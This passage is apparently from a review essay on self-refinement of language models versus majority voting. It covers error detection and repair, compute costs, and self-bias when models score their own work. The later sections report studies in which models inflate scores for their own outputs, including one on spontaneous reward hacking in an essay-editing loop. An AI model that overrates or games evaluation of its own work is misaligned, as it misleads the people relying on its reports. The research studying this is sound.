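The most striking gain was on MATH-500, where Qwen2.5-1.5B went from 29.4% with the plain vote to 58.0% with refinement. The plain score looks low, since Mirzaei's instruction-tuned model of the same size scored 47.3% with one greedy chain and 55.8% with a vote over 16 chains, on a sample of the same problems. The two experiments may have used different versions of the model, but a weak starting point probably explains much of the gain. The critique step explains little of it, because the method still reached 55.6% without that step.

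Two months later, Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Replay Refinement*, tested another combination, this time at equal total compute. Their method revises a solution only until the revision stops changing it:

1. The model samples four solutions.
2. It revises each one with greedy decoding. The prompt tells it to correct any errors, or to copy the solution exactly if there are none.
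3. If the text has changed, the model revises it again. If the text is identical, greedy decoding would only reproduce it again, so the solution keeps its vote and the model starts a new one in its place.
4. When the budget runs out, the most common answer wins.

The budget covers the arithmetic for every token the model reads or writes. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B and the largest budget, this method matched voting on three of the five main maths sets (MATH-500, AMC 2023 and AIME 2024). Voting was better on the other two, OlympiadBench and AIME 2025, by up to 7.3 points. Across five other models, voting scored an average of 1.5 points higher on maths. On LiveBench, a set of logic and spatial puzzles, voting was better for every model tested, by up to 20.4 points.

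On MATH-500, both methods scored 84.6%, although the refining method collected only 15 votes per question and plain voting collected 93. Plain voting had almost stopped improving by then, so the tie doesn't mean that a refined vote is worth six ordinary ones. In a subset of the runs, plain voting rose from 83.2% with a quarter of the budget to 84.0% with all of it, while the refining method rose from 81.6% to 84.0%. The refining method had already caught up at half the budget, since extra votes were adding almost nothing to plain voting's score.

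Most of the method's improvement came from replacing finished solutions with new ones, which added 3.0 to 6.0 points. Revising the first four solutions added at most 2.5. When Bilal and colleagues split revision into a critique and a correction, accuracy on MATH-500 fell by 1.5 points. Single-step revision repaired 663 answers and damaged 357, while the two-step version repaired 244 and damaged 258.

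This balance of repairs and damage also largely predicted which method would win. Bilal and colleagues subtracted damaged answers from repaired ones and divided by the number of revisions. The refining method beat voting by 1.3 points on average where the result was above 0.25%, and lost by 8.7 points where it was negative. However, a few of the wins had little to do with reasoning. In two settings with Google's Gemma 4, only about 40% of the first solutions gave the final answer in the required format, and revision fixed the format in nearly all the rest.

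One MATH-500 problem shows how revision can beat a majority vote. The model has to name the curve (x/2 − 3)² + y² = 10, which is an ellipse because it simplifies to (x − 6)² + 4y² = 40. A vote over 61 samples chose "circle" by 34 to 27, but after revision "ellipse" won by 13 to 5. In one of the revised solutions, the model had derived the right equation but still called the curve a circle, and it corrected this in its third revision. A vote over more samples would probably still have chosen "circle".

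*CoRefine* (2026) reports a more favourable result for refinement that uses the model's confidence to decide when to stop. On most of its benchmarks, the method matched or beat a vote over 20 chains with a half to a twelfth of the tokens. On AIME 2024, for example, it scored 90.0% and the vote 90.6%, with about a fifth of the tokens. A vote over four chains would be a fairer comparison because it would use about as many tokens as the method, and the other 16 chains may have added little. The result is stronger on HMMT 2025, another maths competition, where with one model the method beat the vote by 11.7 points using nearly the same number of tokens. Refinement can therefore beat voting at equal compute, at least when a confidence signal controls it.

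### Other ways to measure the cost

Rereading earlier text can add a lot to the compute that self-refinement uses, but a count of generated tokens leaves it out. Suppose a question has 100 tokens, each answer 300 and each critique 100. Three rounds of the original Self-Refine loop generate 1,500 tokens, the same as five independent chains. But the loop also reads 4,000 tokens, not counting instructions and worked examples, while the five chains read 500. For the same total of tokens read and written, voting could use 13 chains. If a provider charges a fifth as much per token for reading as for writing, voting could use seven chains for the price of the loop.

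Best-of-8, in which the model has to reread all eight solutions before choosing one, was the only method for which Mirzaei could recalculate the compute used for reading. With the 3-billion-parameter model on MATH-500, the recalculation increased best-of-8's deficit from 14.1 points to 16.8. He expects Self-Refine to do worse too, but he hadn't stored the critiques needed to calculate by how much.

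Reading earlier text matters most when it uses tokens that the model needs for reasoning. Nguyen and colleagues compared debate with self-consistency in 980 settings, matching the size of the token window and the number of agents. Self-consistency did at least as well in 93% of the settings, and debate was significantly better in only 0.5%. The gap was largest with small windows and nearly disappeared with large ones. Self-refinement similarly uses part of its token window for reading, but it ends with one answer instead of a vote.

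Voting usually has an even larger advantage in waiting time, but limited hardware can reverse this. On a single graphics processor, Bilal and colleagues measured a median of 78.5 seconds per question for their refining method and 176.5 for voting, with the same accuracy and nearly the same compute. Voting had to generate many more solutions than the processor could run at once. The refining method generated fewer tokens, and it could check a copied passage in blocks instead of regenerating it token by token. When both methods had the same limit on sequential steps, they were equally accurate on MATH-500, but voting used less than half as much compute.

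The comparison is different for tasks such as essay writing, where there is no final answer to vote on. The model could choose the best of several drafts itself, but the result then depends on its judgement. If it chooses arbitrarily, ten drafts are no better than one, and refinement only has to improve on a single draft.

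## Tests of whether models can judge their own answers

Whether a model revises one draft or picks the best of several, the result depends on how well it judges its own work. To revise successfully, it has to detect that an answer is wrong, locate the mistake and repair it. Scores from before and after revision don't show which of these abilities a model lacks, because a model that never notices its errors can get the same score as one that notices them but can't fix them.

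Judging answers well also means accepting the right ones. A model that rejects every answer catches every error, so a test must count the right answers the model rejects as well as the wrong ones.

### Locating a mistake and fixing it

Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, tested finding errors separately from correcting them. They collected 2,186 chains of thought that Google's PaLM 2 had written for five kinds of task: sorting words, tracking objects as they change places, logical deduction, arithmetic and closing brackets in the right order. For every task except brackets, at least three people with no special expertise marked the first wrong step in each chain, and they agreed almost perfectly. A program marked the bracket chains.

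Five models then had to name the first wrong step or say there was none. GPT-4 did best, but even when it checked one step at a time, it was right only 52.9% of the time. PaLM 2, the only model judging its own chains, never got above 25%. Having a model reason about every step before its verdict often made the verdict less accurate. Accuracy fell on the chains that had no mistake, so Tyen and colleagues think each extra check adds another chance of a false alarm.

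To test repair, they gave PaLM 2 the location of its first mistake:

1. PaLM 2 keeps every step before the mistake.
2. It writes the wrong step again at a temperature of 1, with up to eight attempts to produce something different.
3. It finishes the chain from there at a temperature of 0.

As a control, they did the same from a randomly chosen step. The table lists each version's repair rate c, damage rate d, and break-even accuracy c/(c + d).

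| Task | c, true location | d, true location | Break-even | c, random location | d, random location | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 23.5% | 11.1% | 68% | 11.8% | 15.6% | 43% |
| Shuffled objects | 43.9% | 6.7% | 87% | 20.4% | 6.7% | 75% |
| Logical deduction | 36.9% | 11.4% | 76% | 21.6% | 13.3% | 62% |
| Arithmetic | 18.0% | 0.0% | 100% | 10.6% | 8.9% | 54% |
| Brackets | 18.1% | 6.8% | 73% | 5.2% | 15.9% | 24% |

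Giving PaLM 2 the true location of a mistake led to 1.7 to 3.5 times as many repairs as giving it a random location, usually with less damage to right answers. Tyen and colleagues conclude that finding mistakes is the main bottleneck. That seems right for PaLM 2, but "can correct them" overstates its ability to repair mistakes, because even with the exact location it left more than half of its wrong answers wrong on every task. The damage rates are rough because most tasks had only 45 right answers.

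Tyen and colleagues also simulated less accurate error locations. On most tasks, correction fixed more answers than it broke once about 60% to 70% of the locations were correct. GPT-4's overall accuracy at locating errors was 52.9%, below that range.

Reasoning models have since passed this threshold. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) repeated the location test. OpenAI's o3 averaged 84% over the five tasks, and the open model QwQ-32B averaged 74%. They compare these scores with a 40% average for GPT-4, which comes from the prompt that showed it the whole chain at once. This comparison overstates the improvement, because with a better prompt GPT-4 had already scored 91% on shuffled objects, about the same as o3. The improvement is still large for brackets, where o3 scored 89% and GPT-4 never got above 44%.

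However, these models were reading mistakes made by PaLM 2, and an older model's mistakes may be easier to spot than their own. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* provides more direct evidence because its models located errors in their own reasoning, written as a series of separate thoughts. Their judgments of whether an answer was right were accurate 70% to 87% of the time. Without outside help, a loop that returned to the faulty thought and tried again fixed more answers than it damaged.

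### Choosing among several answers

A model can pick the best of several answers without having to locate or repair errors in any of them. *SELF-[IN]CORRECT* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models are better at choosing among their own answers than at producing them. A model answered each question several times at a temperature of 0.7. One of these answers, picked at random, gave the score for generating. The model then read all of them and chose one, which gave the score for choosing. Both scores came from the same answers, so neither could benefit from a better set.

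The study tested 14 models on maths problems, trivia, truthfulness and following instructions. Choosing among their own answers gave significantly better results in only two cases, both on trivia, where Llama 2 70B gained 3.2 points and GPT-3.5 gained 2.1. On GSM8K, Llama 2 70B Chat fell from 42.5% to 36.6% when it chose. The strongest models usually gained a little, as GPT-4 Turbo did on GSM8K, rising from 93.6% to 94.3%.

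Jiang and colleagues may have missed small gains for two reasons. First, when a model's reply didn't name a valid choice, they gave it the score of the worst candidate. Such replies were often below 5% of the total, but they could still matter because most of the differences were only a point or two. Second, the significance tests may have used only some of the trivia questions, because some of the p-values for trivia look too high. A gain of 1.4 points over all 17,944 questions should be significant, but the reported p-value is 0.07.

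The models could reject answers that were obviously wrong. When Jiang and colleagues multiplied or divided the wrong maths answers by 100, or replaced wrong trivia answers with answers to other questions, every model tested chose more accurately. A model's own wrong answers are harder for it to reject, presumably because whatever led it to generate them also leads it to judge them correct.

Picking at random is a weak baseline when the answers can be counted. Mirzaei compared the model's choice in each best-of-8 run with the most common answer among the eight solutions.

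| Model and question set | Average single solution | Model's choice | Most common answer | Questions where they disagree | Only the model's choice right | Only the count right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 70.1 | 71.3 | 79.3 | 30 | 2 | 14 |
| 1.5B, MATH-500 | 44.1 | 46.7 | 58.0 | 55 | 2 | 19 |
| 3B, GSM8K | 84.4 | 84.0 | 89.3 | 17 | 3 | 11 |
| 3B, MATH-500 | 55.7 | 52.0 | 69.3 | 48 | 1 | 27 |
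| 7B, GSM8K | 90.1 | 90.7 | 92.7 | 8 | 1 | 4 |
| 7B, MATH-500 | 67.9 | 71.3 | 72.7 | 24 | 2 | 4 |

The first column of scores comes from his separate pool of 16 solutions, and the last two are derived from his percentages for the 150 questions in each set. For the two smaller models, the choice scored 5.3 to 17.3 points below the count, a significant difference in all four settings. For the largest model, it scored only 1.3 to 2.0 points below, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

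The smallest model picked the first solution in the list about three-quarters of the time. That is close to picking at random, which may explain why its choice scored little better than an average single solution. On MATH-500, the 3-billion-parameter model's choice scored worse than an average solution.

A model's choice among its own answers can beat majority vote only on questions where the two disagree. On GSM8K, disagreements fell from 30 to 8 as the model grew, so the accuracy gap shrank mainly because the larger model picked the most common answer more often. When it picked a different answer, it was still usually wrong. Mirzaei infers that the model's choice is getting closer to the accuracy of majority vote but shows no sign of exceeding it.

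The agreement is clear from these numbers, but the claim about overruling is less certain. In the four settings with smaller models, the choice was right in 8 of the 79 cases where only one of the two was right. For the largest model, it was right in 3 of 11, too few cases to rule out an improvement. Mirzaei also found that, on the 109 MATH-500 questions where every method gave a readable answer, the largest model's choice beat a vote using the same amount of compute by 2.7 points.

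A different judge can change the result. *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* (2026) also holds the samples fixed, with four solutions per problem. The verifier receives one solution for each distinct answer, but not the vote counts. According to the title, verification wins if the verifier is the stronger model, but then the model that wrote the solutions is no longer judging its own work.

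### Approving or rejecting one answer

In a refinement loop, the model often has only one answer to judge. Mirzaei's smallest model approved 300 first answers in the Reflexion loop, 120 of which were wrong. Its detection rate for wrong answers was zero.

The final score didn't reveal this. On GSM8K, the loop scored 74.0%, 3.9 points above a sampling baseline that used the same compute, so it looked like one of the better methods. Forced Reflexion, which always retries, scored 71.3%. Mirzaei recommends that any test of a loop that decides when to act also report how often it acts.

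The 3-billion-parameter model behaved very differently with the same prompt, approving its first answer on 77% of GSM8K questions but only 31% of MATH-500 questions. A single greedy chain gets 61.3% of those MATH-500 questions right, so the model must have rejected at least about half of its right answers. After all the retries, it got one more question right than the greedy chain on each set.

GPT-4 had likewise rejected nearly all of its correct graph colourings. Mirzaei tried only one wording of the question, and a different wording might have produced more balanced verdicts.

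Li tested whether three models could detect their own errors on 500 of the more complex GSM8K problems. GPT-3.5 flagged 137 of its 168 wrong solutions (82%), DeepSeek flagged 17 of 30 (57%) and Claude 3 Haiku flagged 15 of 148 (10%). The test included only wrong solutions, so GPT-3.5 may simply have been more likely to call any solution wrong, though Li interprets the results as a large difference in ability.

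Claude 3 Haiku nevertheless repaired 43 of its wrong solutions (29%) when Li asked it to check each step and correct any errors. It had flagged far fewer wrong solutions than that, so a model can repair an answer that it wouldn't have flagged. The model probably solves the problem again and happens to get it right.

Newer models can also be poor judges of their own answers. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, six models had to match three handwritten texts to their writers' ages and state how confident they were. For five of them, confidence was either unrelated to being right or higher for wrong answers. DeepSeek V4 was right 23% of the time, with an average confidence of 88%. The experiment used only three texts, whose style didn't fit the writers' ages, so it is weak evidence about maths or logic.

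### People and models revising under the same procedure

Few studies have put people through the same revision test as the models. Tao and colleagues did this with paid annotators who had no special expertise. People and models answered each question, then saw the question again with an earlier answer and decided whether to keep it. They did three tasks:

- **Maths explanations.** Given a maths question and an answer that might be wrong, pick which of four explanations leads to that answer (709 questions).
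- **Order of events.** Answer questions about when things happened (250 questions).
- **Film ratings.** Guess the rating from 1 to 10 that goes with a review (908 reviews).

The first two columns below show accuracy. The third shows the mean squared error of the ratings, so a lower number is better.

| | Maths explanations | Order of events | Film ratings (error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, on average | 83.0 → 88.0 | 38.2 → 40.0 | 2.43 → 2.00 |
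| Mistral Large | 75.0 → 74.3 | 45.6 → 46.4 | 1.76 → 1.86 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 77.6 → 77.5 | 49.2 → 48.4 | 2.01 → 2.24 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.9 → 81.5 | 53.6 → 54.8 | 1.59 → 2.06 |
| GPT-4o | 80.1 → 78.7 | 52.8 → 52.8 | 1.76 → 2.02 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94.8 → 95.3 | 53.6 → 52.0 | 1.79 → 1.94 |

Tao and colleagues express each change as a reflection gain, the improvement divided by the first score. People gained 6.0% on maths explanations, 4.7% on the order of events and 17.8% on film ratings. The models' gains ranged from −1.8% to +0.6% on maths explanations and from −3.0% to +2.2% on the order of events. On film ratings, all the models got worse, by 5.1% to 29.2%. Two newer models also got slightly worse on the maths task, with GPT-5-mini falling from 96.8% to 96.4% and GPT-5.2 from 84.2% to 83.1%.

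People changed their answers less often than the models did, and a larger share of their changes were improvements. They also improved answers from others, including those from most of the models. Models tended to revise others' answers towards what they would have answered themselves. This helped if the model was better at the task than whoever had given the answer, and otherwise made the answer worse.

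The comparison isn't entirely even, because people started with lower scores than most of the models on two of the tasks and so had more errors to repair. People could also think before they typed, while most of the models had to answer before any reasoning. The prompt presented the earlier answer as another annotator's and asked whether the model agreed, which may have encouraged changes. With a more neutral prompt, the models changed far fewer film ratings, and the loss shrank but didn't disappear.

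The models showed some ability to detect their errors. On maths explanations, they changed wrong answers 3 to 21 times as often as right ones. On film ratings, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.6.

Even a high ratio may not be enough to raise the score. Suppose a model changes a share w of its wrong answers and a share r of its right ones, and a changed wrong answer becomes right with probability q. The repair rate is then wq. The damage rate is r, because any change to a right answer makes it wrong. Putting these into the break-even condition gives

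w/r > p/((1 − p)q),

where p is the starting accuracy. If the model picks randomly among the three other explanations, q is 1/3, and at 80% accuracy it has to change wrong answers more than 12 times as often as right ones. Suppose it changes 30% of its 20 wrong answers and 5% of its 80 right ones. It is then six times as likely to change a wrong answer, but it repairs 2 and damages 4.

### Models told that an answer is wrong

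To separate finding errors from fixing them, Tao and colleagues then told the models whether each answer to the maths task was correct, without revealing the correct answer.

| Model | First answer | Revised without help | Revised after being told | Wrong answers repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 75.0 | 74.1 | 77.6 | 17.1% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 77.6 | 75.7 | 81.6 | 16.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.9 | 80.7 | 87.2 | 37.2% |
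| GPT-4o | 80.1 | 79.1 | 86.5 | 33.4% |

Accuracy was 3.5 to 7.4 points higher than with unaided revision for these four models, and 1.1 points higher for DeepSeek-R1. The models kept 97% to 99.9% of their right answers, and Tao and colleagues attribute much of the gain to this, especially for the weaker models. But keeping right answers only prevents losses. Accuracy can rise above the first score only if models correct wrong answers, and these corrections added about 6.6 points for GPT-4o.

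Even when models knew an answer was wrong, they repaired it poorly. Ruling out the rejected explanation and guessing among the other three would give the right answer a third of the time. GPT-4o did no better than this, and Mistral and Llama did about half as well, so the latter two must often have stuck with the rejected answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (37.2%) and DeepSeek-R1 (41.3%) did slightly better than guessing, but DeepSeek-R1 had only about 37 wrong answers, so its advantage was about three questions.

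This is evidence that detecting errors is not the only bottleneck, but it probably understates what the models can repair, because most of them again had to answer before they could reason.

Li's accuracy-correction paradox is that the most accurate of the three models in the detection test repaired the smallest share of its errors. DeepSeek got 94% of its first answers right, far more than the other two, but repaired only 5 of its 30 errors (17%). GPT-3.5 repaired 45 of 168 (27%), and Claude 3 Haiku repaired 29%. Li attributes the difference to the kinds of error DeepSeek made, which included fewer simple slips and more misunderstandings of the problem.

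That is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The 95% interval for DeepSeek runs from 6% to 35%, which includes both of the other rates. With three more repairs, DeepSeek would have matched GPT-3.5. The models also classified their own errors, and the sample may have been very small. DeepSeek's shares of 44%, 33% and 22% don't fit 30 errors, but they match four, three and two errors out of nine.

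Li also had each model guess where its mistake was and gave it that guess as a hint. With the hint, the repair rate fell from 27% to 15% for GPT-3.5 and from 29% to 13% for Claude 3 Haiku. Li states in the abstract that hints hurt all three models, but DeepSeek's repairs rose from 5 to 8. Together with the PaLM 2 experiment, these results suggest that a correct location helps a good deal and that a wrong one can be worse than none.

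### Errors in the model's own text

A model may also know enough to correct an error but fail to do so because the error is in its own text. Ken Tsui's *Self-Correction Bench* tests this by placing the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply, then letting the model continue. For example, a model corrects a user's statement that 1 + 1 is 3, but when the same statement is in its own reply, it may stop without correcting it.

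Tsui defines the blind spot as

1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message).

The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without reasoning training. For every 100 errors the models corrected in a user's message, they corrected only about 36 in their own replies. The errors ranged from trivial arithmetic to faulty steps in competition maths. Claude Sonnet 4 had a blind spot of 41.4%.

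Planting most of these errors ensures that the two conditions match, but it makes the effect look larger than in ordinary use. Tsui also showed models, in a user's message, errors they had made themselves and left uncorrected, and they corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The models may have lacked the knowledge to correct the rest, so the position of an error explains only a small part of ordinary failures.

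The blind spot may matter less for self-refinement than for a single chain of thought. A typical refinement program pastes the draft into a new prompt, so the draft becomes part of the user's message. This could help the model notice an error it would have missed while writing, but not if it lacks the knowledge to recognise the error.

Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. Tsui looked at the models' internal activity and found that this worked almost independently of whose text the error was in. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026), however, treats the word as incidental and argues that a text's role in the conversation matters most.

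Reasoning models had little or no blind spot in Tsui's tests. Von Recum and colleagues found something similar when they interrupted nine such models partway through problems the models had already solved. They replaced a step or added one, such as faulty reasoning or an invented mathematical fact, and let the model continue. The models still reached the right answer in most cases, often after a phrase such as "let me check". Rewording the reasoning without changing its content removed many of these expressions of doubt and lowered accuracy. Recovering from some kinds of interruption more than tripled the length of the reasoning.

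## Self-bias and loss of variety after the first draft

When a model does not detect an error in its draft, the draft stays in the prompt for the next round, where it can affect both how the model scores a rewrite and how it solves the problem again. Researchers have studied these effects separately. Self-bias is a model's tendency to score its own output higher than an independent measure does. Loss of variety means later answers resemble the draft more than fresh attempts resemble each other.

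### Measuring self-bias

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, measured self-bias over ten rounds of refinement. For each output i, they took the difference between the model's own score m_i and an independent score q_i:

x_i = m_i − q_i.

The bias is the average difference:

bias = (1/n) Σ x_i.

An average can hide a lopsided pattern, so they also calculated the distance skewness:

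skewness = 1 − Σ|x_i − x_j| / Σ|x_i + x_j|,

where both sums run over every pair of outputs, including each output paired with itself. Skewness is 0 when overestimates and underestimates mirror each other, and 1 when the model overestimates every output by the same amount.

Suppose a model scores three translations 0, −6 and −10, while a human scores them −10, −6 and −12. The differences are 10, 0 and 2, so the bias is their mean, 4. Across all ordered pairs of these differences, including each difference paired with itself, the absolute differences total 40 and the absolute sums total 72, so the distance skewness is 1 − 40/72 = 0.44. If there were four translations with differences of 6, −2, −2 and −2, the one large overestimate would cancel the three small underestimates and the bias would be zero, but the skewness would still be 0.33.

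Xu and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Google's Gemini, Llama 2 7B, Mixtral 8x7B and DeepSeekMoE 16B. There were three kinds of task:

- **Translation.** The models translated 100 passages each from Yoruba, Javanese, Armenian and Igbo into English. A minor error costs 1 point and a major error 5, down to a minimum of −25. The independent score usually came from BLEURT, a program that compares a translation with a reference, converted to the human scale.
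- **Constrained writing.** On CommonGen-Hard, a text scored 1 if it contained all the given words and 0 otherwise.
- **Maths.** The models solved 100 problems from MATH, scoring 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

When each score is either 0 or 1, the bias is the share of answers the model approves minus the share that are right. A model that approves 90 of 100 solutions when 60 are right has a bias of 0.3.

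All six models showed self-bias in translation, and it grew over the rounds. GPT-4 and Gemini had less than the others. BLEURT scores for their translations did not improve, although the models' own scores did. To check this, a graduate student scored 50 Yoruba translations from each of three models, before refinement and after ten rounds. The bias column below is the difference between the two average scores.

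| Model | Human score | Model's own score | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | −15.0 → −15.1 | −6.9 → −0.5 | 8.1 → 14.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | −22.2 → −21.9 | −2.6 → 0.0 | 19.6 → 21.9 |
| Gemini | −17.3 → −18.3 | −8.9 → −0.7 | 8.4 → 17.6 |

After ten rounds, all three models rated their translations as nearly perfect, while the human scores had barely changed. GPT-3.5's bias grew least, but only because the score it gave itself was already close to the maximum. By another automatic measure, refinement made the English more fluent and easier to understand, but it did not make the translations more faithful to the Yoruba.

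Constrained writing is a partial exception. About 2% of GPT-3.5's first texts included every required word, and about 20% did by the fifth round. The first prompt stated the full requirement, so this gain avoids the flaw Huang and colleagues found in the original Self-Refine version of the task. But GPT-3.5's estimate of its own score rose much faster than the real score, which stopped improving after about five rounds. GPT-4 started at about 40% and also stopped improving then. On the maths problems, bias rose for GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini.

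### How a biased score lets a faulty rewrite through

In this version of the loop, the model keeps a rewrite only if it scores the rewrite higher than the previous answer. That should prevent losses, but it works only if the scores are accurate. One Yoruba sentence is about four-month-old mice that used to be diabetic and no longer are. GPT-4 handled it as follows:

1. Its first translation has "four rats without diabetes that have developed diabetes". The human score and GPT-4's own score are both −11.
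2. GPT-4 changes the animals to "four healthy rats". The human score falls to −12, but GPT-4's rises to −10, so the loop accepts the rewrite.
3. GPT-4 then changes "healthy" to "non-diabetic". The human score is −11 again, but GPT-4 now finds no errors and gives a score of 0.
4. No rewrite can beat a perfect score, so under the acceptance rule this mistranslation survives every later round.

Bias can grow in this way even if a model has no preference for its own text, because keeping the highest-scoring version selects for overestimates. Suppose every version of a translation deserves −15, and the model scores each one −10 or −20 with equal probability. The first draft has an average bias of zero. After one rewrite, the final score is −10 unless both versions scored −20, so the average score is −12.5 and the bias is 2.5. With more rounds, the bias approaches 5, although the translations are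 no better or worse.

Another experiment by Xu and colleagues fits this explanation. They sampled between 1 and 32 translations from each of the three open models and, without refining any of them, kept the one the model scored highest. Llama 2 7B's bias rose from 8.8 with one sample to 20.9 with 32, and DeepSeekMoE's from 14.8 to 18.5. Selection can't explain the bias in a first draft, however, because nothing has been selected yet.

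*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) reports inflated scores in a loop without such a filter. The same model edited and scored 23 college application essays over five rounds, and every edit replaced the previous version. Three people also scored each essay without seeing its history. GPT-3.5's scores rose well above the human scores, which fell in the last round. The gap was smaller with GPT-4.

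Pan and colleagues also had the same model score each essay in a fresh prompt. Those scores stayed close to the human ones, even though the model was still judging its own text. The inflation therefore depended on the conversation in the judge's prompt. It appeared when author and judge saw the same number of earlier versions, even just one. When they saw different numbers, the gap between the judge's scores and the human ones was no longer significant. Pan and colleagues suggest that a shared history leads both roles to misread the scoring guide in the same way. They never used a different model as the judge, so the experiment doesn't show whether another model with the same history would also have inflated its scores.

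### Larger models and outside feedback

Xu and colleagues compared three sizes of Llama 2 on Yoruba. Bias kept growing in the models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. It levelled off after the fifth round in the 70-billion-parameter model, but that model was still biased. The comparison covers only one model family and one language.

Outside feedback made a larger difference. A program called InstructScore compared each translation with the reference and reported the location, type and severity of each error, but didn't supply corrections. Over five rounds with this feedback, BLEURT scores improved for GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini. The human score for GPT-4's translation of the mouse sentence rose from −11 to −2 and then −1.

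This shows that the models could produce better translations when they had accurate feedback. It doesn't show that self-bias had limited them, because InstructScore was not only a different judge but also a much better informed one. Another language model with equally poor Yoruba might have missed the same errors.

### Does self-bias persist in newer models?

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, objected that Xu and colleagues had assumed models and people use the scoring scale in the same way. A lenient model would score everyone's work too high, including its own. They therefore fitted a regression, which in simplified form is

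model's score = a + b × human score + g (only if the text is the model's own).

Here a is the model's leniency, b measures how closely the model follows human scores, and g is the self-bias. If a is 0, b is 0.8 and g is 0.25, an answer that people score at 0.5 gets 0.65 from the model if the model wrote it and 0.40 if it didn't.

This objection also applies to an experiment that seemed to rule out leniency. Xu and colleagues gave models translations from a separate system, and GPT-4 and Gemini scored them too low. After each model paraphrased the translations in its own style, its bias rose, mainly because quality fell while the model rated the paraphrases as better. But if b is below 1, a model underrates good text and overrates bad text, whoever wrote it. Paraphrasing changed both style and quality, so the experiment can't separate a preference for familiar style from a failure to detect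 the drop in quality.

Spiliopoulou and colleagues studied 5,364 answers from nine models. They found positive self-bias in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, almost none in two older Claude models, and negative self-bias in Llama 3 8B. The effects were small, around 0.02 on a scale where most average scores were between 0.9 and 1. For GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the bias was larger for logical correctness than for most other qualities. The results don't support a rule that more capable models are less biased.

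A program can provide a better reference than human raters on tasks with objective criteria. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used instructions such as "no commas" and unit tests from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. They measured how often a model marked criteria that an answer had failed as met, then divided the rate for the model's own answers by the rate for answers from unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-bias.

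On LiveCodeBench, the ratio was 20.2 for GPT-5, 6.0 for OpenAI's open 120-billion-parameter model, 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.8 for the largest Qwen3 model tested. On the simpler instructions, 11 of 12 models had ratios above 1, but only two of those results were significant. More reasoning effort didn't reduce the bias there.

A good programmer's remaining bugs may be unusually hard to spot, so Pombal and colleagues grouped programs by how accurately all 12 models judged them. GPT-5's ratio was still between 7 and 15 in the three harder groups. But its verdicts were 97% accurate overall, so a few mistakes can produce a large ratio. Grouping by average difficulty also doesn't account for errors that GPT-5 is prone both to make as a writer and to miss as a judge, which would go uncorrected even without favouritism.

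Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested for self-bias more directly. They measured how strongly a model preferred its own wrong answer to a better one, then repeated the measurement with another model's wrong answer to the same question in place of its own. They counted only the extra preference for its own answer as self-bias.

On a reading test, Llama 4 Scout gave its own inferior answers a 35.3% chance of winning, only 6.5 points more than it gave other models' inferior answers. Qwen 2.5 7B gave its own inferior answers a 30.0% chance, 6.5 points less than it gave those of other models. Across 16 models and nine datasets, uncertainty about hard questions accounted for an average of 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured. Some self-bias remained, especially on open-ended requests, where it was 22.9 points for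 Gemma 2 9B. Most of these models are older than the ones Pombal and colleagues tested.

How a model scores an answer may depend more on whether it is told the answer is its own than on whether it is. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, choose 20 story elements from a list of 200 and then score the selections on a seven-point scale. All the elements had fixed wording, so no model could recognise its own writing style.

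Chae and colleagues found no overall self-preference without labels, once they accounted for the quality of the selections and excluded two models that barely distinguished good ones from bad. With labels, the same selections scored about 4.9 when described as "your own selection" and about 4.5 when described as another model's. All ten models gave higher scores to selections labeled as their own, and whether the label was true made no significant difference.

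This is strong evidence that the label itself changes scores, because everything else stayed the same. Many refinement prompts contain a similar label, such as "your previous answer" in the prompt used by Huang and colleagues. But story selections have no right answer, so the effect on a maths solution could be smaller.

*When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (2025) found that models ranked their own translations more favourably than other models did in four language directions, except for Gemini in Kurdish to English. Recent models therefore still show self-bias, but it varies a great deal by model and task, and earlier methods overstated it. None of these newer tests included a refinement loop, so they don't show whether the bias still grows over ten rounds.

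### Separate attempts and sequential attempts

Self-bias concerns how a model scores an answer, but a draft can also affect the next answer when nothing is scored. Gu, De and colleagues studied this in *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models*. In parallel sampling, a model makes separate attempts and a rule picks the final answer. In sequential sampling, each attempt after the first has earlier ones in its prompt, and the last attempt is the final answer.

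They tested Qwen3, Qwen models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, and Gemini 2.5. For AIME 2025, they sampled 64 separate solutions per question and took votes over random subsets, then compared these with chains of eight sequential attempts. They ran each chain eight times. In some chains the prompt included only the latest solution, and in others it included all of them. They usually left out the models' earlier thinking because it was too long.

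On 167 LiveCodeBench problems, the rule was to pick the program that passed the most tests, including extra ones written by Gemini 2.5 Flash. Hidden tests then determined whether that program was correct.

Parallel sampling did better than successive attempts on the programming problems, as it had on AIME. Gemini 2.5 Flash improved over successive attempts when given only its latest program, but its score stayed flat when given all its previous programs. Successive attempts fell furthest behind parallel sampling on the hardest problems.

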